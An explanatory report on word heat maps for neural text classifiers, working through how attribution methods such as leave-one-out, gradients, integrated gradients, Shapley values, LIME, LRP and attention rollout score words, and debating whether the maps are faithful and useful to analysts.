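# Do word heat maps make neural text classifiers understandable enough for analysts?

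## Text classifiers, heat maps and the people who read them

A text classifier is a model that assigns a document one of a fixed set of labels, with a probability for each. Social media companies use classifiers to find hate speech in posts, and law firms use them to find company emails relevant to a lawsuit. Most classifiers are now neural networks, which give no reason for the label or the probabilities. A common remedy is a word heat map, in which software scores each word in the document by how much it counted towards the label and colours it accordingly. Researchers disagree about whether heat maps explain the label well enough for the people who have to act on it.

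### From a sentence to a label

Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2* is the documentation page of a small sentiment classifier that anyone can download. The classifier labels text positive or negative, and its developers trained it on SST-2, a collection of phrases from film reviews that people had marked as one or the other. One example on the page is "This film was filmed in France," for which the classifier gives the positive label a probability of 0.89.

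Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, go through the steps for BERT, the larger network of which this classifier is a slimmed-down version. Software first cuts the sentence into tokens. A token is the word or piece of a word that a model takes as one unit of input; common words usually stay whole and rare ones fall into pieces. Each token becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in BERT's case, and the vectors pass through twelve layers. In every layer the network recomputes each token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens around it, before and after. To get a classifier, developers add a small network on top and train the result on labelled examples, which the field calls fine-tuning. The added part produces one raw score for each label, z₊ for positive and z₋ for negative, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

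p(positive) = exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + exp(z₋))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A probability of 0.89 corresponds to a gap of about 2.1 in favour of positive. According to the same page, replacing only "France" with "Afghanistan" lowers the probability to 0.08, a gap of about 2.4 the other way.

Large language models can do this job from a written instruction, but *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) gives practical reasons to still fine-tune a network this small. When the labels are fixed and the volume is high, fine-tuned BERT-family networks are far cheaper and faster than prompting a model such as GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the comparison models, both since superseded). They also give a probability for every label, which many commercial interfaces do not.

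Anyone can download the classifier's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, and in principle redo the whole calculation by hand, but a person can't interpret the weights. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) contrast a neural network with a decision tree, where every node is a rule that a person can follow, such as "go left if the review contains 'awful'". BERT has about 100 million weights and no such rules. The weights are also the same for every document, so listing them would not show what mattered in one case.

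Tracing the calculation back from the label does not show which word mattered either, because the classifier mixes information from different words as it processes the text. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, Wiegreffe and Pinter give the example of a vector at the position of the word "movie" that is only 80% "movie", with the other 20% coming from "the" and "good". An analyst who knows this vector was important still can't tell which of the three words made it so.

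### Colouring the words

A heat map replaces all of this with one number per token, called an attribution score. The score is a measure of how much the token counted for or against the prediction, as defined by the method used to compute it. Here is what a heat map of the example might look like, with invented scores.

| Token | this | film | was | filmed | in | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
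| Score for "positive" | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Colour | none | pale green | none | pale green | none | dark green |

The reader sees only the sentence on screen, with one dark word at the end. People also call this heat map a saliency map or word highlighting. Some methods produce signed scores, so a second colour can mark words that counted against the label. Others produce only sizes, so the map shows how much each word counted but not whether it counted for or against the label.

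The scores are computed separately from the classifier's normal operation. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) lists the usual sources, including the model's gradients and the effect of hiding or altering words. These methods are "post-hoc", meaning that they explain a prediction already made, without changing the trained classifier. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, which its developers train so that a stated kind of explanation is valid for it by construction.

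Post-hoc methods are appealing because they work on classifiers that organisations already have. Their advocates can be very confident about the results. According to *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review of the field, users who look at the most salient parts of a heat map can "easily understand" why the model made its decision. This claim assumes both that the dark words are the ones the classifier used and that a person who sees them will draw the right conclusion.

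### What analysts want from a map

In this report, an analyst is someone who reviews or acts on classifier output at work, such as a medical coder, document reviewer or content moderator. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) describes how content moderation works. Automatic systems immediately remove posts that they flag with high confidence. Trained reviewers judge the other suspected violations, including those that users report, and hear appeals from users who think the system got it wrong.

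Some of these people already see highlighted words. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. One organisation used attribution scores to show hired moderators which word had counted most in flagging a review as malicious. At others, the explanations went to loan officers or insurance risk analysts. Very often the readers were the engineers who had built the model, and they want different things from a heat map than moderators do.

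A moderator hearing an appeal wants to check one decision, the removal of a single post. If the darkest word on the heat map is a slur aimed at another user, the label seems to have a sensible basis, but if it is the name of a religion in an otherwise neutral sentence, she has reason to be suspicious.

An audit has a wider purpose, which is to find out whether the classifier has systematic faults that will cause errors on new documents. The fault that worries people most is reliance on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on it. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, built a clean example by planting actors' names in film reviews, so that one name went with praise and another with complaint. A classifier that has picked up the pattern may call a review positive because it names the favoured actor, even if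 the reviewer disliked the film. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, characterise shortcuts in general as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions.

An auditor has to establish both that a pattern is in the data and that the classifier uses it, and it is easy to establish one without the other. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) discuss the word "never" in MNLI, a dataset in which the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present, but they stress that this does not show whether a classifier trained on the dataset relies on the word. In the France example, swapping the country clearly changes the classifier's output, even though a place name is little evidence of the feeling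 a writer meant to express, which is what a sentiment label should measure. (Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023), a blog post about the same classifier, reports that it rated a proposal to go out for barbecue as 98% negative.) However, the swap does not show what in the training data caused this behavior.

In everyday work, the analyst may have no interest in the classifier itself. She wants to judge posts more accurately or more quickly, and a heat map might help by drawing her eye to the one offensive phrase in a long message. She is trying to determine whether the post breaks the rules, and uses the classifier only for hints.

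Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) formalize this dependence on purpose in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They argue that before anyone evaluates an explanation, someone must specify the actions open to the reader, the state of the world the reader is unsure of, and a payoff u(a, s) for taking action a in state s. For the moderator with a queue, the actions are to remove the post or leave it up, and the state is whether it violates the policy. For the auditor, the actions might be to release the classifier or retrain it, and the state is whether it relies on actors' names. The explanation's value is the amount it adds to the reader's expected payoff.

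The framework has an awkward consequence. Let R stand for the best expected payoff that an ideal reader can reach with given information, where "ideal" means that the reader knows all the relevant probabilities and draws every inference correctly. Guo and colleagues prove that

R(text, label, map) = R(text, label)

A heat map is a function of the text and the label, so it adds no information for a perfect reasoner. It can help a real moderator only because she is less than ideal, for instance if she is tired and would have missed the phrase on line nine. Moderators do get tired, so heat maps may still be useful, but their benefit in deciding cases depends on how people read and cannot be established by calculations on the classifier alone. The proof assumes that the classifier is fixed and that the ideal reader is fully informed about it, so it does not apply to an audit, where the auditor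 is uncertain about the classifier. A map made by probing the classifier with altered inputs can hold information about its behaviour that one text and one label do not.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The most important distinction in this field is between an explanation's faithfulness and its plausibility. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model used to reach its prediction, while plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use these terms in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and they have since become standard.

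They use an invented heat map to show that an explanation can improve readers' decisions without being faithful to the classifier. Suppose the software highlights a few random content words whenever the classifier is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Readers will soon find the maps that highlight punctuation unconvincing and distrust the labels that come with them, so their decisions will improve. Yet the map is unfaithful by design, because the highlighted tokens have nothing to do with how the classifier chose its label. The map helps readers because it looks more convincing when the classifier is right than when it is wrong.

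This kind of heat map would be an excellent tool for a moderator working through a queue. It would be useless or even misleading for an auditor, who could read a thousand of them, conclude that the classifier relies too much on commas, and never find a shortcut it actually uses. It would also serve a moderator hearing an appeal badly, though less visibly. The map may help her reach the right verdict, but if she uses it to tell the user which word caused the removal, she will tell him something false.

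Conversely, a perfectly faithful map may help an auditor by exposing the classifier's reliance on "France" but do nothing for a moderator who can already see what the post means. Each map also covers only one document, while an audit concerns the classifier's behavior over thousands. Bhatt and colleagues report from their interviews that heat maps are hard to aggregate, which makes finding systematic errors slow even when each map is sound.

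An explanation can be faithful to a model and still look absurd. Wiegreffe and Pinter imagine a weather system that predicts rain because the god of thunder is angry. If the system really worked that way, the thunder god would be the faithful explanation, and the system's designer would urgently need to know about it. Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that being faithful differs from being convincing. A printout of all the model's weights would be completely faithful but would convince nobody. A map copied from the words that readers would have picked themselves would convince everybody, even though it had no connection with the model. They also describe a reader who sees a heat map of a film review that highlights "the" and "a" but not "awesome". The reader cannot tell from the map alone whether the classifier depends on function words, because of some quirk in its training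 data, or whether the classifier is fine and the map is wrong.

A heat map that looks right deserves the same caution but rarely gets it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, since nothing about it would prompt the judge to check it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility for its own sake as an ethical problem, on the view that persuasiveness serves the explainer's aims but doesn't make the explanation better.

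Asking people whether a map seems faithful does not show whether it is, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg remark, people who knew how the classifier worked would not need the map. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as deleting the highlighted words and watching how the probability changes. These tests rest on differing assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no method to be strictly faithful, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task. They also think the claim that inherently interpretable models are valid by construction needs testing.

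### Predicting what the classifier will do

Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's output after seeing its explanations. The rationale is that a person who understands a classifier should be able to predict what it will do next. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes the concept as a shift from internal faithfulness towards usefulness to the reader.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes two forms of the test. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a given input. This input is not one whose explanation the person has already studied, since an explanation can give away the output for its own input, as when a sentence is coloured green for "positive". In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and the explanation, then predicts the output for an edited version of the input.

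The sentence about France makes a fair counterfactual question. An analyst sees the label, the probability of 0.89 and a map with "France" in dark green, and has to predict the output when "Afghanistan" replaces "France". She can tell from the map that the country affected the output, but not that the change will lower the probability to 0.08.

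## How the word scores are computed

Almost every attribution score comes from comparing the classifier's output for the original text with its output for an altered version. Scoring methods differ mainly in how they alter the text, and that difference alone can move a word's score from strongly negative to zero.

A classifier that knows two words is enough to show this. Suppose its raw score for "positive" is

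f = 2g − 4ng

where g is 1 if the text contains "good" and 0 if it doesn't, and n works the same way for "not". Only four texts are possible.

| Text | g | n | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| good | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| not | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| not good | 1 | 1 | −2 |

On their own, "good" adds 2 and "not" adds nothing. Together they score −2, because "not" reverses "good". The task is to determine how much each word contributed to the −2. The formula is fully known, so any disagreement about the answer comes from the scoring methods.

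The example uses a raw score, like z₊ in the sentiment classifier, rather than a probability, because probabilities barely move when they are close to 0 or 1. With two labels, a small change in the gap between the raw scores changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is about 0.10 for the France sentence, where p is 0.89, and only 0.01 where p is 0.99. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library of ten scoring methods that uses raw scores by default, because softmax makes each label's probability depend on every label's raw score.

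### Leaving a word out

The most direct method removes one word at a time and records how far the score falls:

Aᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i)

For "not good" this gives

- "not": f(not good) − f(good) = −2 − 2 = −4
- "good": f(not good) − f(not) = −2 − 0 = −2

From these scores, an analyst can see what would happen to the text's score if the writer deleted one word and kept the other. They add up to −6, although the text scores only −2, because the −4 that the two words produce together is included in full in each word's score.

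The baseline is the input chosen to stand for "this word is absent". *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) uses the mask token, a placeholder used early in the training of BERT-family networks, when they are trained to predict hidden words. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a token with the value zero instead. The choice can matter a lot on real text. In the earlier example, "France" scores 0.89 − 0.08 = 0.81 with "Afghanistan" as the baseline, and a mask token would probably give a different score.

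A text of d tokens takes d + 1 model calls (runs of the classifier), so the France sentence needs seven and a 400-token complaint needs 401. The method uses only inputs and outputs, so it works even on a classifier that a vendor makes available only through an interface. Lyu and colleagues call such methods "black-box", and Shapley values and LIME are also of this kind. Gradients, relevance propagation and attention are "white-box" methods, which need access to the network's internals.

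### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Deep-learning libraries compute the gradients for all inputs at once, in one forward and one backward pass through the network, so this is among the cheapest ways to get scores. The plain gradient shows only how sensitive the output is to each input. Multiplying by the input itself gives a rough contribution:

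Aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model this is the coefficient times the feature's value, which is exactly what the feature adds to the output. For "not good", both inputs are 1, and

- "not": 1 × (−4g) = −4
- "good": 1 × (2 − 4n) = −2

The scores match those from leaving a word out because f is a straight line in each word when the other word stays fixed, so the slope at one end is enough to work out how far f falls when the word is removed. Real networks curve, so the two methods can give different scores for them.

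The curve can also become almost flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, July 2026), a survey of scoring methods, gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, entirely because of x. But the gradient at x = 1 is 0.034, so gradient times input gives x a score of only 0.034, as if x hardly mattered.

For text, the method gives a separate product for each of the 768 numbers in a token's vector, or embedding, and the software has to combine these products into one score. It can average them or take the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If a token had just two products, 0.3 and −0.3, the average would be 0 and the norm 0.42, so the same token would be blank on one map and coloured on the other.

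Atanasova and colleagues tested scoring methods in five ways, including how well the scores agreed with words that people had marked as important and how masking the top-scoring words affected the model. They scaled each result from 0 to 1. For BERT on a dataset of sentence pairs, gradient times input averaged 0.80 when each token's values were combined using the norm and 0.36 using the mean, compared with 0.20 for random scores. The researchers suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. But the norm is never negative, so the map can't show whether a word counted for or against the prediction.

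### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with flat spots by collecting gradients along a whole route instead of at one point. The route runs in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the route covered so far. For "not good" with the empty text as baseline, both words fade in together, so g = n = α:

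- "not": ∫₀¹ (−4α) dα = −2
- "good": ∫₀¹ (2 − 4α) dα = 2 − 2 = 0

More "good" raises the score in the first half of the route, because there is little "not" to reverse it, and lowers the score in the second half, so the two effects cancel.

The scores now add up to −2, the difference between the text's score and the baseline's. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that this always holds for integrated gradients and call the property completeness. An analyst can therefore read each word's score as its share of that difference.

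Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at m points. With m = 1, the formula gives −4 and −2, the same as gradient times input. With 20 points it gives −2.1 and −0.1, and with 100 points −2.02 and −0.02. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total to within 5% of the right answer, though a translation system needed up to 1,000. They advise developers to check the total and add points if it is off. In this example, 20 points would fail the check because the total of −2.2 is 10% off.

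For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline in which every embedding is all zeros. No real word has this embedding, so the classifier was never trained on such an input. The paper argues that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so a vector of zeros is a natural limit as words become less important. Other baselines can give different scores. If the route starts from "good" instead of the empty text, only "not" changes along the way, and the scores are −4 for "not" and 0 for "good".

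Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on a classifier that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. Most of the top-scoring words made sense, such as "how many" for questions that need a number. But the classifier also treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, which looks like a shortcut.

They also argued that the straight route is the only one that always gives equal scores to two inputs with identical roles. Other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023). This paper offers four corrected versions of these claims, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a stated class of methods.

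### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. When researchers apply it to text, the words are the players and the classifier's score is the winnings. Starting from the baseline, they add the words one at a time, note how much the score changes as each word joins, and average over every possible order:

φᵢ = (1/d!) · Σ [v(words before i, plus i) − v(words before i)]

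The sum runs over all d! orders of the words (two for "not good"), and v is the classifier's score when only the listed words are present.

| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "good", then "not" | −2 − 2 = −4 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| "not", then "good" | 0 − 0 = 0 | −2 − 0 = −2 |
| Average | −2 | 0 |

The result matches integrated gradients because both methods split the effect of a product such as ng evenly between its factors. The methods can differ for other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁, which is smaller all along the route, while Shapley values assign half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

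An exact calculation needs the score of every subset of words, which takes 2ᵈ model calls. That is 64 for the France sentence but more than a billion for a text of 30 tokens. SHAP, the software that made the method popular, therefore estimates the values. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, runs the classifier on a sample of subsets and fits a linear formula, φ₀ + Σφᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present. Each subset of size s gets the weight

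(d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so the formula has to match those two exactly. For "not good" this means that the two scores must add up to −2. The remaining texts, "good" and "not", get equal weight, so the software minimises (2 − φ_good)² + (0 − φ_not)² under that condition. The solution is again 0 for "good" and −2 for "not".

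SHAP users also have to decide what v means when a word is absent. They can put the baseline in the gap regardless of the surrounding words, or average over the words that could plausibly fill it. For "This film was filmed in ___", those would mostly be places. Sarpong and Commey explain that the two options agree only when features are independent, and the words in a sentence are not independent. They recommend that anyone who publishes Shapley values say which version they used.

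### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed approximating the classifier, in the neighbourhood of one text, with a model simple enough to read. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) works on text as follows:

1. Make many copies of the text with random words removed.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls as it gets less similar to the original.
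4. Fit a linear formula to the outputs, using at most K words, and report the coefficients as scores.

In symbols, the software chooses the coefficients w to minimise

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − w₀ − Σ wᵢzᵢ]²

where z is a copy and zᵢ is 1 if word i is still in it. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.

Suppose the copies of "not good" are the four possible texts and all have the same weight. Each coefficient is then the average score of the texts with the word minus the average score of the texts without it:

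- "not": (0 − 2)/2 − (0 + 2)/2 = −2
- "good": (2 − 2)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 0

Weighting all copies equally is a simplification, because LIME gives more weight to copies closer to the original. If each missing word halves a copy's weight, the scores become −2.67 and −0.67. As the weight of the empty text shrinks towards zero, the scores approach −4 and −2, which are the scores from leaving a word out. So LIME can produce either of the earlier results, or anything in between, depending on a setting that people who read the heat map rarely see.

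Each copy requires one model call. Ribeiro and colleagues report that processing 5,000 copies with a simple classifier took under three seconds on a laptop, but that explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. Poché and colleagues give a much lower typical figure, 10 to 100 calls, for methods that alter the text. With fewer copies, chance has more influence on the scores.

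LIME has revealed faults in classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to one that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. One of the highlighted words was "Posting", which came from the message headers. It appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time, until all of it reaches the input. Each unit hands its share down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

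Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

Here R is a unit's share, xᵢ is the value of unit i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight on its connection to unit j in the layer above. *Learning to Explain* (2026) groups LRP with the methods that build on gradients. Like them, LRP takes one forward and one backward pass. It doesn't require choosing a baseline, but zero is an implicit one because a unit with the value zero gets no share.

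LRP needs an actual network and not just a formula. One small network that gives the right score for all four texts has two hidden units, h₁ = g and h₂ = max(0, g + n − 1), and the output 2h₁ − 4h₂. For "not good", h₁ receives 2 and h₂ receives −4. All of the 2 goes to "good". The two words feed h₂ equally, so each takes −2. The totals are −2 for "not" and 0 for "good". (This ignores the constant −1 inside h₂. If the constant also takes a share, the words end up with −4 and −2.)

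Another network gives the same four scores with the formula 2·max(0, g − n) − 2·max(0, g + n − 1). For "not good" its first unit is zero, so LRP passes the whole −2 back through the second unit and gives each word −1. The two networks produce the same score for any given text, yet LRP gives them different heat maps. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a defect because the word scores can depend on accidents of training. An engineer who wants to know how a particular network reaches its output might reasonably disagree.

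### Attention weights

When BERT recomputes a token's vector, it mixes in the vectors of the other tokens in proportions called attention weights, which add up to 1. The network produces them in the course of an ordinary prediction, so one model call is enough and no baseline is necessary. There are separate weights for every layer, however, and a heat map needs one number per token. Attention rollout combines the layers by multiplying them:

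Rollout = Π (A + I)/2

A is one layer's table of attention weights. I is the identity matrix, which represents the part of each vector that passes through the layer unchanged. Suppose the special token at the start of the text, whose final vector goes to the classifier, gives weights of 0.2 to itself, 0.3 to "not" and 0.5 to "good". After one layer, its rollout weights are 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) takes the heat map from this token's row after combining all the layers.

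Attention rollout can't score the words in "not good" because the formula f = 2g − 4ng contains no attention weights. Where rollout does apply, its scores are never negative and are the same for both labels. They can show where the network drew information from, but only partly, because information also moves through parts of the network other than attention. Researchers still dispute whether attention weights explain anything.

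Hybrid methods multiply each attention weight by its gradient, so the resulting score is specific to a particular label. *Learning to Explain* describes several of these methods, including one that first discards the parts of the attention mechanism that only track grammar or word position.

### Training a second network to mask the text

Most of these methods compute their scores from scratch for every document. *What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, February 2026), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a method that does most of the computation once, in advance, by training a second network, the explainer, to give each token a mask value between 0 and 1. The software multiplies each token's embedding by its mask value and runs the classifier, whose weights stay frozen, on the result. A value of 0.25 shrinks the embedding to a quarter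 of its length without changing its direction, which is meant to reduce the token's influence while preserving its meaning.

Training minimises the sum of four terms:

L = L_c + L_e + L_a + L_tv

L_c is low when the classifier still predicts the right label from the masked text. L_e is low when the classifier is as unsure as possible about the text left by the opposite mask. L_a penalises masks that expose too much or too little text. L_tv penalises differences between the mask values of neighbouring tokens, so that the exposed parts form continuous stretches.

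The explainer has so far been tested only on DNA, with a classifier that assigns sequences of about 250 tokens to biological groups. Applying the masks reduced accuracy on the broadest grouping (four categories) only from 99.05% to 98.39%, while inverting them reduced it to 46.70%. The masks clearly preserve useful material, but they leave much of the sequence exposed, with a mean value of 0.73. Rounding each value to 0 or 1 cut accuracy to 76.42%, so a simple highlighted/not highlighted display would lose much of the mask's information.

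The explainer took 15 hours and 40 minutes to train and then masked 103,638 sequences in 20 minutes. LIME averaged 26 seconds per sequence for each grouping, or about a month for one grouping across the whole set. At those speeds, the explainer is faster overall, including training time, after roughly 2,200 documents, which a large platform would reach very quickly.

Berman and colleagues find their masks much easier to read than LIME's scattered highlights, partly because the L_tv term favors continuous stretches whether or not the classifier relies on them. The masks also don't show whether a highlighted part counts for or against the prediction. The team leaves ordinary text to future work.

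### Why the answers differ

The table sets the methods side by side for a text of d tokens.

| Method | What the score measures | Baseline | Model calls | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a word out | Effect of deleting this word and keeping the rest | The text without that word | d + 1 | −4 | −2 |
| Gradient × input | Effect of a slight change, scaled up to the whole word | Zero, implicitly | 1 forward and 1 backward | −4 | −2 |
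| Integrated gradients | Share of the change as all words fade in together | Empty text | 20 to 300 gradient calls | −2 | 0 |
| Shapley values | Average effect of adding the word, over all orders | Empty text | 2ᵈ, or a sample | −2 | 0 |
| LIME, even weights | Slope of the best linear fit | Copies with words removed | One per copy | −2 | 0 |
| LRP | Share of the output passed back through the network | Zero, implicitly | 1 forward and 1 backward | −2 or −1 | 0 or −1 |
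| Attention rollout | Share of information drawn from the word | None | 1 | n/a | n/a |

All of these numbers are correct. The word "good" raises the classifier's score by 2 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 2 when "not" is present. Leaving a word out measures its effect only in the text as written, where "not" is present, so "good" gets −2. Shapley values average the two cases, so "good" gets 0. Similarly, "not" has no effect without "good" and lowers the score by 4 with it, so "not" gets −4 by leaving it out and −2 by Shapley values.

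People make mistakes when they use scores that answer a different question from the one they have. A user who wants to know which word to delete so that a post will pass the filter needs the leave-one-out scores. If he gets Shapley values instead, he may take the 0 for "good" to mean that deleting it would change nothing, when it would raise the score from −2 to 0. An analyst who wants to account for the whole −2 would be equally misled by leave-one-out scores, which add up to −6.

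Sarpong and Commey trace differences like these to five choices behind the methods:

- the value function, which defines what it means for a word to be absent
- the reference, which is the input that the text is compared with
- the path from the reference to the text
- the perturbation distribution, which settles which altered texts count and how much
- the conservation rule, which governs how a quantity such as LRP's relevance passes back through the network

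Each attribution method depends on some assumptions and not others. On real classifiers, where nobody can write the formula down, the methods often disagree substantially. One paper concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them, including the baseline, the number of samples and the known failure modes. With the checklist, an analyst could see what a heat map measures, but she would still have to work out whether that is what she needs to know.

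### What one score per word leaves out

None of the answers for "not good" shows the most important fact about the classifier, that "not" reverses "good", because one score per word describes a sum. If the classifier were a sum, with a fixed amount for each word, its scores for "not good" and the empty text would add up to the same total as its scores for "good" and "not". Here the first pair adds up to −2 and the second to +2. The difference of −4 is the interaction between the words, and no pair of separate word scores can reproduce it. The evenly weighted LIME fit, the best available sum, predicts 1, 1, −1 and −1 for the four texts in the first table, so it is wrong by 1 for each text.

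A second classifier, f = −2n, ignores "good" and counts "not" as negative wherever it appears. It also scores "not good" at −2, with the same Shapley values of −2 for "not" and 0 for "good". The two classifiers therefore produce the same heat map for this text, but the first gives "good" alone a score of 2 and the second gives it 0. An analyst with only the map could not tell which classifier she had, so she could not predict how it would score the next text.

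Some methods score pairs of words. The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sarpong and Commey cover, gives 2 to "good", 0 to "not" and −4 to the pair. These three scores describe this classifier completely. But a text of six tokens has 15 pairs and one of 400 tokens has 79,800, and there is no obvious way to show pair scores by colouring words.

### From scores to colours

The scores still belong to tokens, and a long word may consist of several. Poché and colleagues score whole words by default, because fragments and special tokens are hard to interpret. Suppose "unwatchable" splits into "un", "watch" and "able", with invented scores of −0.4, 0.3 and −0.2. The sum is −0.3, the average is −0.1 and the largest in size is −0.4, so the word could be anything from pale to dark red depending on which is used. Only the sum preserves completeness. Methods that remove words can instead remove all the pieces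 at once, but the result may not equal the sum of the separate scores. For example, removing "not" and "good" together changes the score by −2, but removing them separately gives −4 and −2.

Conventions for colour also vary. Sundararajan and colleagues use red for positive scores, blue for negative ones and grey for zero. Ribeiro and colleagues give each label its own colour, so green words point to Christianity and magenta words to atheism. In both schemes the strength of a shade or the length of a bar represents a number, which software often rescales first. Atanasova and colleagues, for example, show scores rescaled to between 0 and 1. If the software rescales each text separately, the top word always gets the darkest shade, whether its original score was 0.58 or 0.02. A moderator comparing two posts then can't tell from the colours that one label rested on a single decisive word, while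 no single word mattered much to the other. Sarpong and Commey's checklist therefore also covers the display, including whether the scores keep their signs and whether anyone has rescaled, clipped or merged them.

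## Three views on whether heat maps are enough

A heat map gives each word a single number, which hides how words combine, and the number depends on the scoring method. Researchers who accept these limits still disagree about whether analysts should rely on heat maps. Some think the maps are good enough to catch the mistakes that matter in practice. Others think developers have to build the explanation into the model. A third group cares less about the explanation itself than about whether it helps people make better decisions.

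### Good enough to catch mistakes

Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, start from a weakness in how developers usually check a classifier, which is to measure its accuracy on labelled documents set aside from training. If those documents share a quirk with the training data, a classifier that relies on the quirk gets a high score. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the label. A person who sees only the predictions has little chance of noticing that a classifier relies on the ID number, but a map with the number highlighted would make it obvious. Even a person who doesn't understand machine learning could spot the problem if they knew that an ID number is no evidence of illness.

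They tested the idea on the posts about Christianity and atheism, using support vector machines (SVMs), an older type of classifier that is not a neural network. They trained one SVM on the original posts and another on posts with many of the misleading words removed. To test both on text from outside those posts, they collected 819 web pages about each belief.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
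|---|---|---|
| Trained on original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would get 50% of the web pages right. Anyone who chose a classifier by the usual test, its accuracy on newsgroup posts, would pick the worse one.

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. Each saw six posts, with the two classifiers' highlights side by side and up to six words highlighted per post for each, and said which classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The experiment had four versions with 100 people in each, and participants in all four were good at picking the cleaned classifier. They did better with LIME than with a simpler method that removes influential words until the label changes, and much better when software chose the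 six posts systematically instead of at random.

The choice of posts matters because one of the standing complaints about heat maps is that they are hard to aggregate. The software first scores every post with LIME and gives each word j an overall importance,

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

where Wᵢⱼ is the word's score in post i. It then picks posts one at a time, always taking the post that adds the most importance from words the reader has not yet seen highlighted. A second post that highlights only "Posting" adds nothing, so the reader gets six different pieces of information and not the same one six times. This procedure always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

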